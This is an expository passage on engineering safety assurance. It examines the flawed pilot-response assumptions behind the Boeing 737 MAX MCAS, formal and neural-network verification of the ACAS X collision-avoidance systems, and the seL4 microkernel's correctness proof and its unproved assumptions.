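A major hazard may reduce the crew's control of the airplane or increase their workload. According to Rushby, American guidance sets a target of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major hazard, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing could therefore let MCAS depend on one sensor if an unintended activation was classed as major, but not if it was classed as catastrophic. The class also determines how much evidence DO-178C requires for the software. A mistake in the second or third step could relax the reliability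 target by a factor of 10,000, and no amount of checking in the fifth step would reveal it.

Boeing did rate one MCAS failure as hazardous. To meet the 10⁻⁷ target for such failures, it counted a 1-in-1,000 chance that the airplane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself only had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities criticized this calculation in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a reliability target.

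### What Boeing knew about pilots' reactions

Evidence for the two assumptions about pilots came from FAA guidance and simulator tests. The guidance tells test pilots who have deliberately caused a fault to wait before correcting it, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to treat these four seconds as a fact about all pilots. In that time, MCAS would move the stabilizer just over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

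The panel found no studies that support the figures. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A manufacturer must justify the recognition time it assumes only if that time is less than one second, so it can assume one second without explanation, even for a fault that most people would take far longer to recognise.

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the pilots' response whatever the cause of the movement, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had no stick shaker and no warnings about airspeed and altitude. The airline crews had all of these at once, and the warnings called for different procedures. The crew on the Lion Air airplane's previous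 flight, which had the same fault, went through three checklists, only one of which was for a runaway stabilizer.

The movement was also hard to recognise as a runaway stabilizer. Boeing expected crews to identify a runaway from continuous movement, but MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later. Boeing had concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim each time.

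The available response times differ widely:

| Source of the figure | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| FAA guidance for test flights | 4 seconds |
| Boeing's simulator tests, typical response | About 4 seconds |
| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 seconds |
| Lion Air flight 610, first activation | At least 10 seconds |
| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, first activation | About 12 seconds |

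The accident times run from when the stabilizer started moving to when the crew first used the trim switches, based on the NTSB's description of the recorder data. The pilots may have pulled on the column sooner. The NTSB gives no figure of its own for how long a crew should take, but it criticises the assumption that action will be "immediate". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many minutes.

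The test pilot who took more than 10 seconds in 2012 judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in later versions, but did not tell the FAA. The House Transportation Committee accepts that no rule required Boeing to do so, but calls the omission inexcusable.

Boeing's two simulator results deserve very different weight. A test pilot who expects a fault will probably respond in four seconds whether or not an airline crew would, so in Good and Turing's formula the two probabilities are nearly equal and the logarithm is close to zero. The slow response is much less likely if every trained pilot recognises the fault quickly than if some do not. One such result is little evidence of how often pilots will be slow, but it was enough to show that a slow response could destroy the airplane.

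### Why the guideline did not catch the assumption

ARP4754A, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. Following it should expose false assumptions. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, developers should identify, validate and verify all system requirements, including safety requirements, and decide what to do about every assumption. They should also analyse how functions depend on one another. Boeing chose to meet the guideline's objectives on the MAX, and the FAA agreed to its plan.

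But Boeing applied the guideline only to the parts of the airplane it had changed, and the angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737. Boeing carried over its assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading without formally validating them again. As with the incubator's dial, a change elsewhere meant that the accepted assumptions were no longer true, because with MCAS a false reading could move the stabilizer as well as set off warnings.

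Boeing also recorded its assumptions in "coordination sheets", separately from its database of requirements, so an engineer who changed a requirement had no obvious prompt to check the assumptions behind it. After the 2016 redesign, pilots re-evaluated MCAS in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard class. But the panel found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software after the one designed only for high speeds. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis.

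Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered one worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had rated that case catastrophic before adding MCAS, so it did not update the analysis afterwards. A false reading from one sensor seemed less serious, and Boeing did not analyse it separately.

According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing employee authorised to certify work on the FAA's behalf asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Six months later, a colleague answered a similar question by saying, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. An assurance case would have required evidence for this answer, and feeding a false reading into the software would have refuted it.

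### Testing an assumption about people

A better simulator test would begin with a false sensor reading, so that the stick shaker, conflicting instruments and stabilizer movements all occur as they would in flight. The crews should be airline pilots with a range of experience who do not know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots represented the people who would fly the MAX. The United States requires airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries require only a commercial licence.

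The panel also recommended tests in which pilots deliberately depart from the assumptions, for instance by leaving the airplane out of trim. These tests measure how much delay the airplane can tolerate, regardless of who is flying it. The simulator has to be realistic too. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which is the only way to trim the stabilizer once the crew has used the cutout switches. On the real airplane, that force increases with airspeed and with how far the airplane is out of trim.

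Even good trials can support only a modest claim about how quickly crews respond. Suppose that unintended activations occur 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, the rate allowed for a major hazard, and that every slow response ends in a crash. To keep crashes to 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be slow. By the 3/n bound used for driverless cars, Boeing would have had to test 30,000 crews without one slow response to show this. A trial with a few dozen crews can disprove the assumption but cannot confirm it to this standard. Designers therefore have to make the airplane tolerate slow crews, and they can treat the pilot's delay as a variable in a proof.

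Developers also need to keep checking the assumption once the airplane is in service. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same airplane flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. The crew countered several activations before the captain noticed that the airplane was trimming itself nose-down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them how to regain control. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned the motor off again.

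This was direct evidence against the assumption of prompt recognition, and the flight recorder captured it. But the captain's maintenance entries mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy. To monitor the assumption, Boeing and the airlines would have needed to define in advance what evidence would count against it, such as a sensor disagreement followed by more than four seconds without a correction, and to search the recorded data for that evidence.

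After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the signs of a false sensor reading and instruct pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The order again relied on an assumption about what crews would do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives an earlier example of how such an order can fail. After a Helios Airways accident in 2005, the FAA required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major American airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. After more such reports, the FAA added a compulsory briefing before the first flight of the day.

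### A false assumption, a poor design or a failure of disclosure

*Safety board* (Koenig and Krisher, 2019) reports that Boeing initially maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The earlier Lion Air flight gives this some support, since that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Both captains in the crashes had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the report did not analyse the crews' actions, so it does not settle whether they made mistakes. This matters less for the safety argument than it might seem, because the argument depended on ordinary crews responding well almost every time.

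Others put more weight on the design. The House Transportation Committee compares the MAX with the KC-46, a military tanker on which Boeing had already used MCAS. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could disable it by pulling back on the column. In its return-to-service review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed its own instructions for safe design, which required engineers to remove a hazard, or reduce it through design or warnings, before relying on pilots.

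The third explanation is that Boeing prevented people who might have objected from understanding MCAS. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in 2013 record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. On the day in March 2016 that Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

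Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly identified it by name as a new system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers. The committee concedes that Boeing gave the FAA such information and that intentional deception is hard to establish. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, different FAA groups had only parts of the information, and the certification documents did not show clearly how MCAS worked. Supervision was also limited, since the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing had about 1,500 people doing certification work on the FAA's behalf.

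These explanations are compatible, but correcting each problem would have had a different effect. If MCAS had compared two sensors and shut down when they disagreed, neither false reading would have activated it, however slowly the crews reacted. If every crew had restored the trim within four seconds, each activation would have moved the stabilizer by only about a degree. Fuller disclosure alone would have prevented nothing, but it would have given regulators and pilots a chance to challenge the assumption. The panel's informed judgement, which nobody can test, is that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

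In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". The committee took this as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate. In its response to the committee, quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing acknowledged that it had made mistakes.

### Changes to the rules

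In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the MAX, and all other large airplanes certified in the United States, wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly to a fault. The reassessments were to account for every alert that might accompany the fault. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, to develop methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and then to require the use of those methods. The last two recommendations were for standards for cockpit systems that show crews which problem to deal with first, and for a rule requiring such systems.

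Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew, and it calls for safety assessments to use realistic pilot response times. In August 2024, the FAA revised its general rule on system safety. An advisory group had proposed the change in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed it up. The revision deals mainly with hidden failures and combinations of failures, rather than with how manufacturers should measure crew responses.

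## Aircraft collision avoidance: showing that a specification meets its requirements

Collision avoidance systems depend on pilots responding promptly, as Boeing's argument for MCAS did, but researchers have made the pilot's delay a variable in a proof about one such system, ACAS X. The FAA has been developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must now carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit the airplane's vertical speed.

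The engineers of TCAS worked out its advice from the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X takes its advice from a table computed in advance, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the advice given determine the probabilities of the next state. The designers attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. The computer scored every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored scores and issues the advisory with the best one. The table is the best compromise under those penalties, but its advice is not guaranteed to prevent collisions.

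In Zave and Jackson's formula, A, S ⊢ R, the table is the specification S. The other two terms are:

- The requirement R is that no other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Engineers call such an event a near mid-air collision. The forbidden zone is shaped like a hockey puck with the airplane at its centre.
- The assumptions A are that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and changes vertical speed at a quarter of g or more, about 8 ft/s². The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed, and its sensors make no errors.

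R cannot always hold, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them. A more realistic claim is that the table gives a safe advisory whenever one exists.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

The table covers about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice, and each can lead to infinitely many flight paths. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, made the problem manageable by leaving the table out of the proof. They proved the conditions under which each advisory is safe, then compared the table's advice with those conditions.

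Their model is a hybrid system, which joins continuous motion to decisions made at separate moments. Let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, s the speed at which it shrinks, h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, v the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a its vertical acceleration. The motion is then

r′ = −s,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

where the dash means the rate of change. After an advisory to climb, the pilot may choose any acceleration of at least g/4 until the aircraft reaches the advised speed, and after that may fly in any way that keeps it at or above that speed. ACAS X may then repeat its advice or change it, any number of times. The theorem has the form

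p → [α] q

which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of the program α. Here p places the intruder in a safe region, α is the repeated cycle of advice, pilot's choice and motion, and q keeps the intruder out of the puck. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, so the result also depends on that program being sound.

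The safe region for a climb is derived from the slowest response that the assumptions permit. In that response, the aircraft's path curves upwards while it gains vertical speed, then becomes a straight climb. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft on or above this path, so the advisory is safe if the intruder stays beside or below the puck as the puck moves along the path. An aircraft that starts in the safe region and follows the advice stays in the region, so one check of the present situation covers all later times.

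They wrote the region in two ways. One refers to every future moment, which suits the proof but is too slow to evaluate billions of times. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. They proved that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this example to show how a safety proof for one version of a model can carry over to another.

### A worked encounter

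Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 25 seconds. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 25 ft/s, which is 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot does nothing for d seconds and then accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s², reaching the advised speed about 3 seconds later. If the aircraft could reach that speed instantly, it would gain 25(25 − d) feet in the time left. The gradual acceleration costs it 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 feet, so the vertical separation when the aircraft meet is

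25(25 − d) − 39 feet

The separation is about 461 feet if the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, but only about 86 feet if the pilot takes 20 seconds, which violates the requirement. The derivation is equally correct in both cases, and only the assumption about the pilot has changed. The longest delay that meets the requirement in this encounter is about 19.4 seconds. Trials of the kind that Boeing should have run for the MAX are needed to establish whether real crews respond within 5 seconds.

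Jeannin and colleagues' theorem for delayed responses is stricter than this example because it allows for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way before complying. If the pilot accelerates downwards at g/3, the rate used in their 2015 comparison, for the whole 5 seconds, the aircraft must then stop its descent before it can climb. After 25 seconds it is about 20 feet below the intruder's height, so the advisory that gave 461 feet of separation is outside the safe region for these values. With a delay of 3 seconds, the same mistake still leaves the aircraft about 300 feet above the intruder. An assumption about reaction time therefore has to specify what pilots may do during the delay as well as how long it lasts.

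### Comparing the table with the safe region

In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters in a version of the table from July 2014. The advice was outside the safe region in 44,306 of them, or about 1%. In 11,524 of those the aircraft were too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

The 2015 comparison covered the next version of the table at all 648,591,384,375 stored points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the total), which are points where the table's advice is outside the safe region although another advisory is inside it. The other 97.7% includes both points where the advice is safe and points where no advisory is provably safe. The 2016 paper gives separate figures for about 196 billion points at which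 the previous output was "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need do nothing. With the same delay and acceleration limit, about 8% of these were counterexamples and another 6% had no provably safe advisory.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s towards an intruder 600 feet above it, which is descending at 25 ft/s. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, they will cross altitudes before then and be about 560 feet apart vertically when they meet. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4, the aircraft gains another 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, which leaves them 32 feet apart. Following the advice therefore causes a near collision, unless ACAS X corrects the advice in time.

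After seeing the early results, the designers objected that the test was too strict, because ACAS X by design often begins with mild advice and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues agreed and proved a wider region safe, one in which an advisory is acceptable if later advice can still make the encounter safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

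These remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart and closing at 90 ft/s, with the intruder 300 feet higher. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to act on that advisory and cannot act on a new one until 2 seconds later, no later advisory is guaranteed to prevent a near collision. An initial advisory to climb would have prevented it.

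A counterexample is not always dangerous, because the proved regions are cautious and exclude some safe situations. The comparison can also miss unsafe advice. Most situations in flight fall between the stored points, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points, so Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test and not a verification. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when an aircraft is near the ground. They proved that advice within the regions is safe, but only tested whether the table's advice falls within them.

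The comparison still changed the design, because one counterexample exposed an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began to improve. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it fell outside the safe region. Their analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight, a strong assumption that *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too.

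### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives horizontal advice: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer mentioned in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

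Each network has 300 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to reason about, but with 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The program in *Reluplex* (2017) searches for an input that violates a given property, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between the points of the original table.

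*Reluplex* reports results for ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
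| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The developers responded differently to the two false properties. The "weak left" counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures came from a tendency to repeat the previous advice, which the developers decided was acceptable. That property was wrong because it did not match what they wanted.

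Verification has since become much faster. The 41 proofs in the table's first row took more than four days of computing in 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the ACAS Xu properties are a routine benchmark of 186 problems, each with a time limit of about two minutes. But 8 of the 13 programs in the main contest gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer somewhere in the full set of benchmarks, so the choice of tool is also a source of doubt.

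### From single advisories to whole encounters

None of the ten properties refers to a collision. Even if a network always advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, the turn may begin too late or the next advisory may reverse it. The requirement concerns the positions of two aircraft over time, so a proof must also include the equations of motion and cover the repeated cycle of advice and response. Engineers call this a closed-loop analysis. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues for this approach. It also provides two open-source systems for research, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, because parts of ACAS X were not public. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

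Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions by working backwards from every possible collision. They divided the collisions into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speed, heading and previous command. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to check whether they would have issued the command that led to the collision. They then repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If every path back runs out of possible earlier states, no collision is possible. If a path leads back to aircraft separated by more than the system's range of about 60,760 feet, then a complete encounter ends in a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks.

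The search found collisions in less than a minute, and the same encounters ended in collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. They had assumed that sensors were perfect, that every command was obeyed immediately and that the intruder flew straight, so neither a slow response nor a sensor error caused the collisions. In one encounter, an aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder's path when the networks turned it back. The analysis does not separate faults in the original table from faults introduced by training.

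Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of conditions. If the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, the system with rounded inputs is safe at each one-second step. Checking the 3.7 million cases took a computer about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, which work on unrounded inputs, but designers could build the rounding into the product. The proof also does not cover lower speeds, and the original networks allowed a collision at 964 ft/s.

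*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) combines the two lines of research. It takes the safe region from the proof about motion and checks whether a network for vertical advice selects only advisories that the region permits. The theorem about the region has no time limit, so a successful check guarantees safety for an encounter of any length. This approach also removes the need to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together. Earlier analyses had proved such networks safe in some special cases and unsafe in others.

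Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, aim for exact agreement with the table. Their "Safety Net" compares a network's advice with the table at every stored point and keeps a list of the errors. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. For HorizontalCAS, the networks matched the table at 99.65% of the points, and the networks and list together take up 4.76 megabytes. A real product would be much larger, because the full ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in this trial.

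The combined system matches the table at every stored point, which is evidence that the implementation meets its specification. If the table's advice to stop climbing would put an aircraft in an intruder's path, the Safety Net reproduces that advice exactly, so the table still needs its own proof against the requirement.

### What simulation adds

Engineers had tested the ACAS Xu networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters before anyone tried to prove them safe. They drew the aircraft's manoeuvres from statistics of real flights and included sensor errors. From these simulations they estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, a kind of estimate that a proof does not provide. Simulation can also include turning intruders and slow pilots without becoming much harder to analyse, while each of these complicates a proof. But the estimate is only as accurate as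 the traffic model, which new kinds of aircraft could make out of date.

Bak and Tran tested whether simulation would have revealed the collisions they had found. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, the batches averaged about 17 collisions. With the aircraft converging vertically as well, the average was only 0.07, so about 93% of batches would have none. A batch without collisions is therefore almost as probable with these faulty networks as with perfect ones, so by Good and Turing's formula it is hardly any evidence that such collisions are impossible. It is better evidence of their frequency, since by the 3/n bound it would show that they occur in no more than about 2 in a million encounters of the kind sampled.

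Random sampling also missed some classes of collision. In the same-height simulations, every collision involved an intruder flying at 928 ft/s or faster, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s. Simulation can still find serious faults, and the ACAS X team had independently used it to discover the "do not climb" problem. The team also received encounters built from Jeannin and colleagues' counterexamples, which it could use to test the complete system, including the parts the proof left out.

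Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without it. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few new ones does well on this measure. But if the requirement is that the system must never cause a collision, the one encounter in which the networks turned an aircraft back into danger shows that they fail it.

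## The seL4 kernel and airliner software: showing that code meets its specification

A correct table of collision-avoidance advice can still fail to prevent a collision if the software that looks up the advice has a bug, or if another program on the same computer overwrites the table. The operating system, and above all its kernel, keeps programs from interfering with each other. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, and divides memory and processor time among the other programs. A fault in the kernel can therefore harm everything on the computer, whereas the damage from a fault in an ordinary program may be confined to that program.

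Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which implies thousands of faults in each system. A microkernel is far smaller, because file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4, developed in Sydney, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language when its developers finished proving, in July 2009, that the C code follows the kernel's specification in every possible situation. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), who describe the proof in *seL4*, call this property functional correctness and believe that no one had proved it before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

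### From the specification to the code

The developers described the kernel at three levels in the language of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checked the proof. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the thread that the processor runs next. A thread is a program, or part of one, that the processor can run or pause.

| Level | Which thread runs next | Size of the whole level in Isabelle |
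|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | The first ready thread in a search from the highest priority to the lowest | 13,000 lines |
| C code | The same, with the search written in pointers and arrays | 15,000 lines |

The developers wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. They could run real programs on the prototype, using simulated hardware, before the kernel existed. They then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because Haskell programs need a large body of supporting code that would have been hard to verify.

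One level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower level can do that is visible to programs running on the kernel. The executable specification always picks a ready thread of the highest priority, which is acceptable because the abstract specification allows any ready thread. If the scheduler switched to a thread that was still waiting for a message, the refinement would fail.

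To prove refinement, the developers defined a relation R between the states of the two levels. For example, a chain of pointers in memory might correspond to a list of threads in the specification. Let s be a state of the lower level and σ a state of the higher one. The proof has to establish, for every step that the lower level can take:

if s R σ and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and s′ R σ′

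If the two levels start in matching states and the lower one takes a step, the higher one can take a step that makes them match again. Since every step preserves the match, the two levels continue to match for as long as the kernel runs. Refinement is also transitive. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

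Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. Some are simple, such as that no two objects in memory overlap. Others justify shortcuts in the code. For example, the kernel can reuse a piece of memory only if nothing still refers to what was there. Searching all of memory for references would be slow, so the kernel makes one quick check of a pointer, and a series of invariants proves that this check is enough.

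The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything to the memory they control, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from a program can therefore crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow its buffers.

### What the proof cost and what it found

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 went into work specific to seL4. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take only six person-years. For comparison, they cited a rule of thumb that a high-grade security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard, costs about $10,000 per line of code. At that rate,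 evaluating seL4 would have cost $87 million and provided much weaker assurance than the proof.

The work needed to change the kernel depends on how many invariants the change affects. One new system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

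The proof of the first refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Roughly half corrected bugs in algorithms or design, such as missing checks on a program's requests. By the time the developers began the second refinement, student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof then revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero.

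These numbers don't show that testing finds only a tenth of the bugs. Students were using the kernel for their own projects, not running a test campaign, and the C code was probably less mature than a finished product, since it had 160 defects in 8,700 lines, or about 18 per 1,000. The executable specification is better evidence for the value of proof. It had been tested a fair amount, yet a surprisingly large share of the bugs that the proof found in it were simple typing errors.

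### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed without proof:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- The hardware works as its manual describes. Overheating or radiation can make this false.
- The hand-written assembly code is correct, including the part that saves one program's registers and loads another's.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. These hold copies of recently used data and of the table that translates memory addresses.
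- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper state.

Many devices can write to memory directly, without going through the kernel, and the later security proofs also assume that this feature is off. The proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

In March 2026, Heiser included crashes among the failures that verification rules out, subject to these assumptions. Four months later, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical fault that could crash the kernel. A program could have the kernel clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised an error while running kernel code. Only programs with the authority to rearrange memory could cause the crash, but the fault was in every earlier version. Some of those versions had a completed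 proof, which missed the fault because it assumed that cache operations were correct. The release also fixed a fault in the code for switching between programs, which the proof had likewise assumed to be correct. That fault could let one program overwrite a register value belonging to another.

The theorem was still true, since it guaranteed correct behaviour only if the assumptions held. The right places to look were also already on the list of assumptions. In 2009, Klein and colleagues warned that their treatment of cache operations was valid only if the kernel used them correctly, and explained how further proof obligations could check this. The developers have since examined the unproved code more systematically. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, came out of an audit of code outside the proofs, and the AI company Anthropic reported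 a number of the problems.

### Removing the compiler from the list

The compiler, GCC, was the largest piece of software on the 2009 list, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Even a perfect compiler might interpret C differently from the proof, because the C standard is ambiguous and kernel programmers break some of its rules on purpose.

The developers first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that the verified kernel at first crashed when compiled with CompCert, because the instructions for linking the compiled pieces relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. This was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem still did not apply where the kernel departed from the standard.

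They therefore left the compiler alone and checked its output. For each function in the kernel, a tool derives a mathematical description of the machine code from a formal model of the ARM processor. The tool converts this description and the description of the C code into a common form, and two automatic solvers try to prove that the machine code refines the C code. If GCC mistranslates a function, the proof for that function fails, so nobody has to trust GCC.

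When GCC optimised the code moderately, the check succeeded for all the C functions in the original proof. At GCC's next level, which developers normally use for the kernel, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Klein and colleagues attribute the failures to limits of the tool and to special instructions missing from the processor model, not to errors by GCC. System calls typically take 15 to 25% longer at the moderate level than at the next one.

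The check reduces the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. This base no longer includes the compiler and linker, but it does include the checking tool, its solvers and the processor model. Other researchers had tested the processor model extensively against real chips. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced a similar result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor architecture to have one.

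### Why correct code was not yet secure

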